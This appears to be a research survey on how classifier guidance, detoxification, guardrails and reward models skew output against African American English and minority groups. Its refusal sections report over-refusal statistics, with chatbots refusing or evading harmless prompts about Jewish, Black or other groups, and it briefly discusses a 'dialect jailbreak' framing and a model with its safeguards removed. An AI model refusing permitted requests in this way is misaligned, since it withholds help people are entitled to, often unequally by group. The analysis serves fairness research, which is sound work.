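The closest work on text concerns reward models and uses weaker conditions. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) constrains training so that a reward model's average probability of ranking the response people preferred above the alternative is the same in every group. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) requires average rewards to be approximately equal across groups when the true quality is the same. Neither condition requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups, so neither guarantees that group shares stay fixed as steering strength changes.

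### What calibration and equal distributions each give up

A classifier can satisfy both calibration and strong demographic parity if the attribute is equally common in every group. In the opening example, a developer could equalize the score distributions in several ways, and these would give very different results at w = 5.

| Scores | Calibrated in both groups? | A's share | Output with the attribute |
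|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in A; 0.1 or 0.9 in B | yes | 9.6% | 86% |
| 0.5 for every text | yes | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 at random in A; B unchanged | only in B | 50% | 70% |
| correct scores of 0.1 or 0.9 in both | yes | 50% | 90% |

Scoring every text 0.5 makes the classifier useless. Assigning A's scores at random protects A's share, but half of the texts about A still lack the attribute. A classifier that is as informative about A as about B avoids both problems. Building one may require many more labeled texts about A, and some texts may remain hard to judge.

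If the attribute is more common in one group, no classifier can be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same distribution of scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a short proof. Calibration means that 80% of the texts that score 0.8 have the attribute, so the scores of those texts add up to the number that have it. The same is true at every score, so a group's average score equals its attribute rate. If 60% of the texts about A and 90% of the texts about B are non-toxic, calibrated "not toxic" scores must average 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so the two distributions must differ.

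StayFair is meant to equalize score distributions between groups, separately among images with the attribute and images without it. This goal still conflicts with calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibrated scores can't even have equal group averages in both comparisons unless the groups have the same attribute rate or the classifier is perfect.

Making the distributions equal also forces a minimum error. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows that when the true values are distributed differently in different groups, any predictor that satisfies statistical parity must have a large error in at least one group. With rates of 60% and 90% and a common average score m, the errors in the two averages add up to

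|m − 0.6| + |m − 0.9| ≥ 0.3

At least one group's average score is therefore wrong by 15 percentage points or more.

The effect on the output depends on which scores the developer changes. Suppose texts about groups A and B are equally common before steering, and a perfect classifier gives every non-toxic text a score of 1 and every toxic text a score of 0. Suppose also that steering removes all the toxic texts, which lowers A's share to 40%. The developer could restore A's share to 50% by raising the scores of three quarters of the toxic texts about A to 1. One in six generated texts would then be toxic, all of them about A.

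Another way is to lower the scores of a third of the non-toxic texts about B to 0. The output would contain no toxic texts and A's share would be 50%, but the classifier would reject harmless texts about B. If the program filters finished drafts, it would also need to generate 25% more. Both changes satisfy strong demographic parity, so the condition alone doesn't determine how good the texts about each group will be.

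A developer who knows which group each text belongs to could instead leave the scores alone and multiply each group's weights by a constant. In the opening example, multiplying the weights of texts about A by 9.4 at w = 5 would bring A's share back to 50%. The scores would stay calibrated, but half of the texts about A would still lack the attribute. The developer would also need to find a new factor for each steering strength and identify the group of every text, which is difficult for dialects.

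The choice between calibrated scores and equal score distributions depends partly on why the attribute rates differ. If a generator really writes more abuse about A, calibrated scores help remove it, and the developer can address A's lower share separately. But if the rates differ only because raters misread a dialect as offensive, calibrating to their labels reproduces the mistake, and equal score distributions could be closer to the truth.

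## What detoxification did to dialect and identity mentions in language models

Two 2021 studies found that steering language models away from toxicity also made them worse at predicting text in African American English (AAE) and text about minority groups, and that stronger detoxification generally made these predictions even worse.

### Four detoxified versions of GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified a medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways, all using labels from Civil Comments. PPLM changes the generator's hidden states, and GeDi uses a small language model as the classifier. Filtering generates ten drafts and returns the one that PPLM's classifier scores as least toxic. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues GPT-2's training on comments that people labeled non-toxic and uses no classifier during generation.

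Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. If a model assigns probability P(x) to a tweet of n tokens, its perplexity is P(x)^(−1/n), so doubling the perplexity halves the probability of a typical token. They left filtering out of this test because it only selects among finished drafts and doesn't change the model's probabilities.

PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in Standard American English, which Xu and colleagues call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The difference compounds with every token, so PPLM cut the probability of a 20-token tweet's exact wording about 1.7 million times more if the tweet mentioned a minority. But a model can still write about a group in other words, so this number doesn't measure how much the group's share of the output fell.

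The tweets that mention minorities came from a separate keyword search, so they may also differ from the others in topic and style. The dialect comparison has less of this problem because each AAE tweet had a counterpart in Standard American English. Perplexity rose more for AAE in that comparison too.

Xu and colleagues used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, to remove toxic tweets from the test sets. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions minorities, so it probably also removed some of the harmless tweets that detoxification would have affected most. The test may therefore understate the damage.

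### The effect of turning up GeDi

GeDi has an explicit guidance strength, so Xu and colleagues could measure how the gap between the dialects changed as they increased it. With no steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on Standard American English. With stronger steering, the ratio rose to almost 400.

Krause and colleagues had used a strength of 30 for GeDi, but perplexity became nearly infinite at that value. An exponent that high leaves a low-scoring word with almost no probability, and one such word can make the perplexity of a whole tweet extremely high. Xu and colleagues therefore set the strength to 0.3 when they compared GeDi with the other methods.

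The experiment fits the prediction that a higher exponent enlarges errors in the scores, but it doesn't show whether GeDi systematically overstated the toxicity of AAE. A token that loses nearly all its probability raises perplexity far more than a boosted token lowers it, so the ratio would also have risen if GeDi's scores were noisier for AAE but didn't overstate its toxicity on average.

To test the models' writing, Xu and colleagues gave them the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect to continue. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. They found all the detoxified versions less toxic, but usually also less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. More than 80% of the crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations less relevant than GPT-2's.

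Crowdworkers' ratings were consistently worse for AAE prompts than for Standard American English prompts, especially for relevance, where they preferred GeDi only half as often. GeDi continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". With 50 prompts per dialect, the exact differences are uncertain, but the ratings show that the problem affected generated text as well as perplexity.

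### A larger model with filtered training data

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text, after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. These thresholds left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They also tested PPLM and an output filter, which generated up to four drafts and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01.

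The methods worked very well by automatic measures. Given harmless prompts, the ordinary model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation in 25 that Perspective scored above 0.5. Combining all three methods, with the strictest training filter, reduced that chance to 1%. Human raters also found less toxicity after detoxification.

The training filters made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. Before filtering, it predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards, it did worse on the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest of the four ethnic groups to predict, but filtering worsened the model's predictions for them the most. So filtering also hurt predictions about groups the model had handled well.

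The unfiltered model already had a higher perplexity on tweets in African American English (about 250) than on tweets in Standard American English (120). Filtering the training data increased perplexity more for African American English.

The thresholds help explain why. Welbl and colleagues note that they are much lower than the 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating comments, and that Jigsaw focused its efforts to reduce bias in Perspective on higher scores. At a threshold of 0.05, a calibration error of three percentage points can remove harmless text about a group from the training data, as when a document that should score 0.03 gets 0.06.

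Unlike Xu and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification hardly affected text quality. Raters judged the continuations almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4 percentage points. However, these were continuations of general web text, and the researchers didn't break down the ratings by dialect.

### A severe bias that perplexity would miss

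Perplexity can also make a bias look small. Welbl and colleagues prove this for an output filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can lower the probability of a text of n tokens by at most a factor of ε, so

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter accepts all texts about male actors but only 1% of those about female actors, and each text is 100 tokens long. The loss on texts about female actors rises by at most 0.046 per token. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, their perplexity rises by less than 5%. But if the generator wrote about male and female actors equally often before filtering, the share of texts about female actors falls from 50% to 1%.

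Welbl and colleagues found that choosing the best of four drafts increased the loss by no more than 0.13 per token for any group they tested. They warn against taking this as evidence that the filter was fair. A large gap between groups shows that a model has become worse for one of them, but group shares can change a lot even when the gap is small.

### When most of the flagged text is harmless

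After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with Perspective's high scores. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text. Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the discrepancy grew with stronger detoxification. (For the combination of all three methods, only three texts scored that high, so that result means little by itself.)

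Perspective's scores are meant to be calibrated, and on the ordinary model's output, higher scores corresponded to more toxic ratings. Detoxification can undo this calibration by changing which texts remain. Suppose Perspective gives 1,000 generated texts a score of 0.8, and 800 of them are toxic. A detoxification method then removes 95% of the toxic texts and 30% of the harmless ones, leaving 40 toxic and 140 harmless texts. They all still score 0.8, but only 22% are toxic.

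If a developer keeps detoxifying until these scores fall too, most of the text that disappears will be harmless, and much of it may be about minorities. In the ordinary model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, the share of continuations above 0.5 that contained "gay" rose to 30.2%, and the share that contained "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

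Identity words made up more of the high-scoring text after filtering because filtering had removed much of the rest. This doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote more about gay people. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

Comparing prompts in the two dialects gave a similar result. For the ordinary model, the chance of at least one continuation in 25 with a high toxicity score was 72% after AAE prompts and 59% after prompts in Standard American English. The strictest training filter reduced these to 22% and 14%. But human raters found hardly any difference between the dialects before filtering (11% and 10% toxic) or after (2% and 4%).

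This is the closest either study came to checking calibration by group. It suggests that Perspective overestimated the toxicity of what the model wrote after AAE prompts. But the human ratings covered only 100 continuations for each model and dialect, so a real difference of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

### Biased labels or unfamiliar text

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labeled comments. Raters misjudge AAE, and many toxic comments target minorities, so the labels associate both AAE and mentions of minorities with toxicity. The results for DAPT support this explanation. DAPT learned from the same labels as the other methods, but it uses no classifier whose errors could have caused its bias. Replacing PPLM or GeDi with fine-tuning would therefore not avoid the problem.

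Another possible explanation is a mismatch between the training and test data. Xu and colleagues trained their systems on news comments but tested them on tweets, and they acknowledge that this probably caused part of the rise in perplexity. If AAE is rarer in the comments than in the tweets, the mismatch could have hurt AAE more even with perfect labels. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on comments chosen regardless of their labels would have helped separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the labels, but they report no such test.

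The role of miscalibration is also an inference, because neither study compared scores with observed toxicity rates within each group. The studies do not show how far the scores were off or how much of the damage better calibration would have prevented. Other research has shown that classifiers trained on such comments overestimate the toxicity of harmless text about minorities. Raising the scores to a power or filtering at a low threshold then suppresses that text. Miscalibration is therefore a likely cause, but probably not the only one.

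### Filters and guardrails on current models

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) describes a newer decoding method that still reduces toxicity by steering generation with this kind of classifier, here trained on Jigsaw's toxic comments. The classifier is 94% accurate on held-out data, but that figure doesn't measure its errors on African American English (AAE).

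No one seems to have repeated the 2021 perplexity tests on a current model. Outsiders would also find it hard to repeat the experiments with training filters, because most developers no longer publish their filters, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 publicly available filters for toxicity, language or quality on web documents in both dialects. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAE documents. The documents also differed in length and probably in subject, so dialect may not explain the whole difference.

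African American English (AAE) made up no more than about 0.2% of documents in each of the 12 training collections examined. In C4, filtering with a list of banned words had already reduced its share from 0.11% to 0.07% before Welbl and colleagues applied their own filters.

Even these small shares may be too high, because the dialect detector was badly miscalibrated on web text. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the documents it had identified. They found features of the dialect in only 23% of those to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names. Welbl and colleagues used the same detector, but on tweets, the kind of text it was built for.

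Many current systems also have a guardrail, a separate model that blocks prompts or responses it classifies as unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mention transgender people, compared with 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of the sentences that mention women, compared with 19.4% for men. The other two guardrails showed the same pattern.

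These rates would be much lower for ordinary text, because at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged each sentence. The guardrails flagged only about 2% to 4% of the sentences that no filter had flagged. Part of the gap between women and men may also reflect a real difference in content. In their earlier study, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed.

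Two students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate of how often guardrails are wrong. The result does fit the earlier finding that people often see no harm in text that automatic systems flag.

### Refusing harmless prompts

Chatbots can also leave out a group by refusing to answer questions about it. Xu and colleagues mention an early example, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. In current models, refusals usually come from training on human preferences or safety examples rather than from a classifier that scores each token. These refusals can resemble the bias in the 2021 experiments, but they are not direct evidence about classifier guidance.

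In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked two commercial models to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to complete 169 of them in English, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, but refused none of the same sentences in Swahili. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

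Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 had a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person". They had 50 sentence templates, and no number of refusals out of 50 gives that percentage. The figure is probably a share of all refusals, since 30 out of 169 is 17.8%. If so, and if they used every template with every group, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a "Black person", or 60%.

Many of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues call neutral practically invite a stereotype, so refusing to finish "A Black person tends to..." is defensible. Refusing only in English is harder to defend. In Swahili, 51.2% of GPT-5.2's completions about race and ethnicity contained a stereotype, compared with 39.2% in English. Part of this gap may come from the refusals, if the model that judged the answers counted refusals as free of stereotypes.

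Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of statements about minorities, but it refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, was given a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, its reply was a refusal to write anything discriminatory.

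The table shows how often some of the models refused harmless prompts from ToxiGen and from BOLD, a set of prompts based on Wikipedia sentences about people and groups.

| Model | Refused, ToxiGen | Refused, BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.9% | 0% |

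Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits are stable within a family of models. The Llama models don't fit this conclusion well. On BOLD, their refusals fell at every step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, although the last drop may be partly due to the final model's larger size.

A model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. Across the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that test for unnecessary refusals, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave an unsafe answer to 0.2% of the harmful ones.

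### Dialect in current chatbots

The recent evidence on dialect is more mixed. Haq and Saldías (*Dialect vs Demographics*, 2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete Wikipedia sentences. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users said they were Black than when they said they were white. When the instruction was in African American English (AAE) and didn't mention race, refusals nearly disappeared. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect gets past the model's safeguards.

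Their counts suggest a simpler explanation. Almost all the refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 prompts in each condition, there were 630 evasions when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 when it was in Standard American English and didn't mention race. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the statement about race, and AAE had no advantage over Standard American English. Singlish, the English dialect of Singapore, reduced evasions further, to 16.

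*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports that when researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the writers of tweets, it refused 42% of the prompts with tweets in African American English and 39% of those with tweets in Standard American English. It usually objected to judging people at all, which is reasonable. The other two models tested almost never refused.

Safety training may also reduce some differences between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one whose safeguards had been removed. On questions in AAE, the version without safeguards was about as accurate, but its explanations were simpler, with readability scores 11% higher. The researchers interpret this as a stronger tendency to adapt to the user's dialect. But removing the safeguards may have simplified the model's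 answers to everyone, so confirming their interpretation would require the same comparison on questions in Standard American English.

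## Reward models as the classifiers of current systems

In current chatbots, a reward model usually does the steering. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, after a person or another model has marked the better one. The usual method turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted preference:

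P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward. If the first response's reward is 0.5 higher than the second's, the model predicts that 62% of raters would prefer the first.

### Training against a reward is a form of guidance

Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. Without a restraint, it would drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the reference model. For each prompt, the ideal result is the distribution q that maximizes

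average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ P)

P is the reference model's distribution, KL measures how far q has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

P_β(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

This is the steering formula again. The score is exp(r), and the guidance strength w is 1/β.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. The reward equals β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm in the KL term. The quantity to maximize then becomes

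β × ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ P_β)

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in P_β sum to 1, and it doesn't depend on q. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice of q is P_β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

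The group-odds formula therefore applies to reward models too. Suppose a language model uses each of two styles for half its responses, the responses are equally good in both styles, and the reward model scores one style 0.5 too low.

| β | Equivalent guidance strength | Share of the underrated style |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 26.9% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.6% |
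| 0.1 | 10 | 0.7% |

At β = 1, the two styles' shares of the output match the predicted preferences of 62% and 38%. At β = 0.1, the same mild preference leads to almost all outputs using the preferred style. This would happen even if the reward model's prediction were correct and 62% of raters did prefer that style.

The table shows the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

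A developer who tracked the total KL during training would hardly notice the loss of a small group of responses. Removing every response from a group with share p, while keeping the rest in the same proportions, produces a KL of −ln(1 − p). For a group that makes up 1% of responses, that is only 0.01.

### Using a reward without training

Best-of-N sampling applies the reward model after generation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that developers also use best-of-N widely while training leading models. By the reranking formula given earlier, best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N × R(y)^(N−1), where R(y) is the share of the model's responses to that prompt with a lower reward. So best-of-N is also guidance, with the response's rank as the score and N − 1 as the strength.

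*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares this distribution with the one from the reward formula. The two are identical if the reward is proportional to the logarithm of R(y), apart from a constant. Otherwise, an error in the reward can affect them very differently. If the reward model underrates one of two equally common styles by 0.5, the effect on best-of-10 depends on how much rewards vary within each style. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the underrated style makes up about 32% of the output. If they hardly vary, it is chosen only when all ten drafts are in that style, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

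Developers often estimate the KL divergence between best-of-N output and the reference model with the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.40 for ten drafts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this estimate can be far too high. If there are only two equally likely responses, the true KL cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however many drafts the program compares. At that limit, the program always picks the same response and never the other, so a low KL does not prove that the style has changed little.

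A softer version picks one of the n drafts at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's output distribution approaches P_β, with λ in place of β, and that the remaining KL shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

Reward-guided decoding intervenes while the model is writing. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that change the model's last hidden state before it picks each token. RE-Control trains a second network, using 349,000 prompts, to predict the final reward from unfinished text, and follows that prediction's gradient, much as PPLM does with a classifier. Kanai and colleagues' own method, AISP, needs no such training. It adds random noise to the hidden states, scores the finished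 responses, shifts the average noise toward the noise that led to high rewards, and repeats. In their experiments, AISP reached higher rewards than best-of-N with the same number of responses. Searching more efficiently for high rewards also makes it easier to find responses that the reward model overrates.

Huang and colleagues demonstrate this problem on grade-school math questions. As the number of sampled answers, N, grew, the reward of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to reward errors on rare responses, which a larger sample is more likely to include. They measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error over the reference model's responses. By that measure, an error of 0.5 on 1% of responses counts the same as an error of 0.05 on all of them, although the larger error could nearly eliminate that 1% from the output.

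### Which reward errors reach the output

Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to the score of every response to one prompt. This multiplies every response's weight in the formula for P_β by exp(3/β). Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels that factor, so the output distribution stays the same. Best-of-N doesn't change either, because the drafts keep the same ranking.

Training on pairs doesn't determine this constant, because the loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. So if an answer to one user gets a reward of 2 and an answer to another gets 1, the first user didn't necessarily get a better answer.

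The constant also cancels in group-based reinforcement learning, a common training method that samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. But a bias toward one kind of response doesn't cancel. If two equally good responses in different styles get rewards of 1.5 and 1.0, the average is 1.25, and training makes the first style more likely and the second less likely.

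Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, call this the reward fairness problem. They studied customer-service agents that can answer directly, ask a question, report progress, or check before acting. During training, they instructed the agent to use one of these strategies for each example and compared responses only within that strategy, so a constant preference for a strategy canceled out. The same method could be applied to dialects by comparing AAE responses only with other AAE responses. This would remove the pressure against the dialect but leave the reference model's preference in place.

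The table compares three errors that could affect AAE.

| Error | Training with a KL penalty | Best-of-N | Fixed reward threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| every response to an AAE prompt gets 0.5 too little | no effect | no effect | rejects more responses to AAE users |
| every response written in AAE gets 0.5 too little | reduces AAE in the output | reduces AAE in the output | rejects more AAE responses |
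| good and bad answers to AAE prompts get rewards that are too similar | AAE users get more bad answers | no effect if the order is right | depends on the threshold |

A gap in rewards between prompts matters mainly when a developer applies a fixed threshold, which might be used to block responses with low rewards or to keep only responses with high rewards as training data. Suppose the threshold is 1, and rewards for answers to Standard American English prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold then rejects 16% of these answers. If equally good answers to African American English prompts get 0.5 less, it rejects 31% of them.

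The case in the last row of the table can also produce a large difference. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common before training, and the reward model scores good answers 0.3 higher than bad ones for Standard American English prompts but only 0.2 higher for AAE prompts. At β = 0.1, the trained model would give bad answers to 4.7% of the Standard American English prompts and 11.9% of the AAE prompts.

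### Rewards for African American English responses

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on AAE. They started with RewardBench, a set of prompts each with a better and a worse response, and removed the programming prompts, leaving 1,843. They then used 20 grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the prompts and responses in AAE, and checked how often each reward model still preferred the better response.

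All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American English (AAE) versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred a response that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" An error like this changes how two responses to the same prompt are ranked, so it doesn't cancel when they are compared.

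Mire and colleagues also compared rewards for the AAE and Standard American English versions of each response. When the prompt was in AAE, every model gave the Standard American English version a higher reward on average, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. If these are in units of the standard deviation of the paired differences, as is usual for such tests, and the differences are roughly normal, the Standard American English version would get the higher reward between 63% and 80% of the time. The gap was only slightly larger when the prompt was in Standard American English.

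However, the reward models may have scored the rewritten AAE texts lower partly because they were unnatural. In an earlier test, AAE speakers rated the naturalness of tweets rewritten by the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six models scored Standard American English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference. But most of these texts were tweets, and the models scored them without a prompt, which isn't how developers use reward models. The evidence for a general bias against AAE responses is therefore weaker than the results on the rewritten text suggest.

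It's also unclear how often a chatbot should answer in AAE. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used Standard American English. If most users feel that way, a reward model's moderate preference for Standard American English could be correct. Even then, training at a low β would leave almost no AAE responses for users who feel differently.

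The reference model may already favor Standard American English before any reward is applied. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested predicted continuations in Standard American English better, even after text in African American English (AAE). When choosing a continuation after AAE text, one of the models, Phi-4, picked the AAE version 40.1% of the time. If a reward model then underrated the AAE version by 0.5, training at β = 0.5 would reduce that share to about 20%. But Gemma-3 picked the AAE version 63.4% of the time, so not every model prefers Standard American English when choosing a continuation.

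### Rewards for answers to African American English prompts

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems written in both dialects. Elle paired both versions of each problem with the same correct answer and compared the rewards. Eight of the ten models showed a significant gap between the two.

The direction of the gap depended on the model and the task. One Skywork model scored answers to the Standard American English version 0.48 higher on average, while another scored them 0.22 lower. Across all ten models, answers to the Standard American English versions scored higher on algorithm problems (+0.43) and lower on logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14), with no significant difference in math. The effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Two AI2 reward models, built on the base and instruction-tuned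 versions of the same Llama model, had gaps of +0.41 and −0.19 respectively.

Elle warns that such biases could spread to language models trained with these rewards. But in this test the answer stayed the same and only the prompt changed. If the gap in reward between prompts is the same for every response, it cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared, so even the largest gap would have no effect on the trained model or on best-of-N. It would matter if responses were judged against a fixed threshold.

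Elle also concludes that these reward models are too unstable to correct the dialect gaps that language models already have. All eight language models in the study solved fewer problems when the text was in AAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. But whether a reward model could help depends on how reliably it prefers a correct answer to a wrong one in each dialect, and Elle scored only correct answers. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues comes closer to measuring that reliability.

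A further experiment did compare responses to the same prompt. Elle asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word or part of a word, and scored words that appeared only in the dialect texts or only in the Standard American English texts. The dialect words scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. This doesn't necessarily show a bias toward dialect, because the examples of Standard American English words include "Calculate" and "regardless", which are poor answers to the question in any dialect.

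### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models learn preferences from human raters, but they also keep some leanings of the language models they are usually built from, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The researchers had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

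The pattern held across 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with relationships or with individual achievement. Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher and achievement words lower than Llama-based models did, with effect sizes of about 0.4. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models' word probabilities, before and after instruction tuning.

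To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Closing the gap between the Gemma and Llama models took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained in two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

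These are differences between responses to the same prompt, so they don't cancel. They can also affect the output twice. If a developer builds the language model and the reward model from the same base model, a bias toward certain words raises both P(y | x) and r(x, y), and the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model with the same bias.

The experiments concern values expressed in single words, not the treatment of social groups. But they show that the same preference data can produce different rewards, so checking the raters and their labels isn't enough to predict how a reward model will treat a group.

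### Fairness constraints on a reward model

FARO, the training method in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, limits group differences in the average probability that a reward model assigns to the response people preferred. The groups consist of preference pairs, sorted by a trait of the user or the people in the prompt. A developer can require the averages to be similar in one of three ways:

- across all groups (demographic parity)
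- across groups, separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and incorrectly (equalized odds)
- across groups within each level of a trait that may legitimately matter, such as age (which the paper calls counterfactual fairness)

During training, FARO adds each violation to the ordinary loss, with a weight that increases while the violation persists. To save computation, it compares each group with one reference group instead of every other group, so nine groups need 8 comparisons instead of 36.

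These constraints equalize how well the reward model agrees with recorded preferences. Like calibration, they can't reveal a bias in the human judgments themselves.

The paper's main theoretical claim is that fairness transfers from the reward to the trained language model. If developers train two models from the same reference at the same β, one with a FARO reward and one with an ordinary reward, the FARO model should have no larger group disparity, apart from a small error term. To prove this, the paper argues that larger reward differences produce larger differences in probability, and concludes that a smaller disparity in the reward must produce a smaller one in the output.

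That conclusion doesn't follow, because FARO equalizes averages and a low β changes them unevenly. Suppose β is 0.1 and each prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. The table gives the reward model's probability for the response people preferred, and how often the trained model would generate it.

| Reward model | Predicted preference, group A | Predicted preference, group B | Trained model, A | Trained model, B |
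|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal averages | 60% for every pair | 90% for half, 30% for half | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| unequal averages | 60% for every pair | 70% for every pair | 98.3% | nearly 100% |

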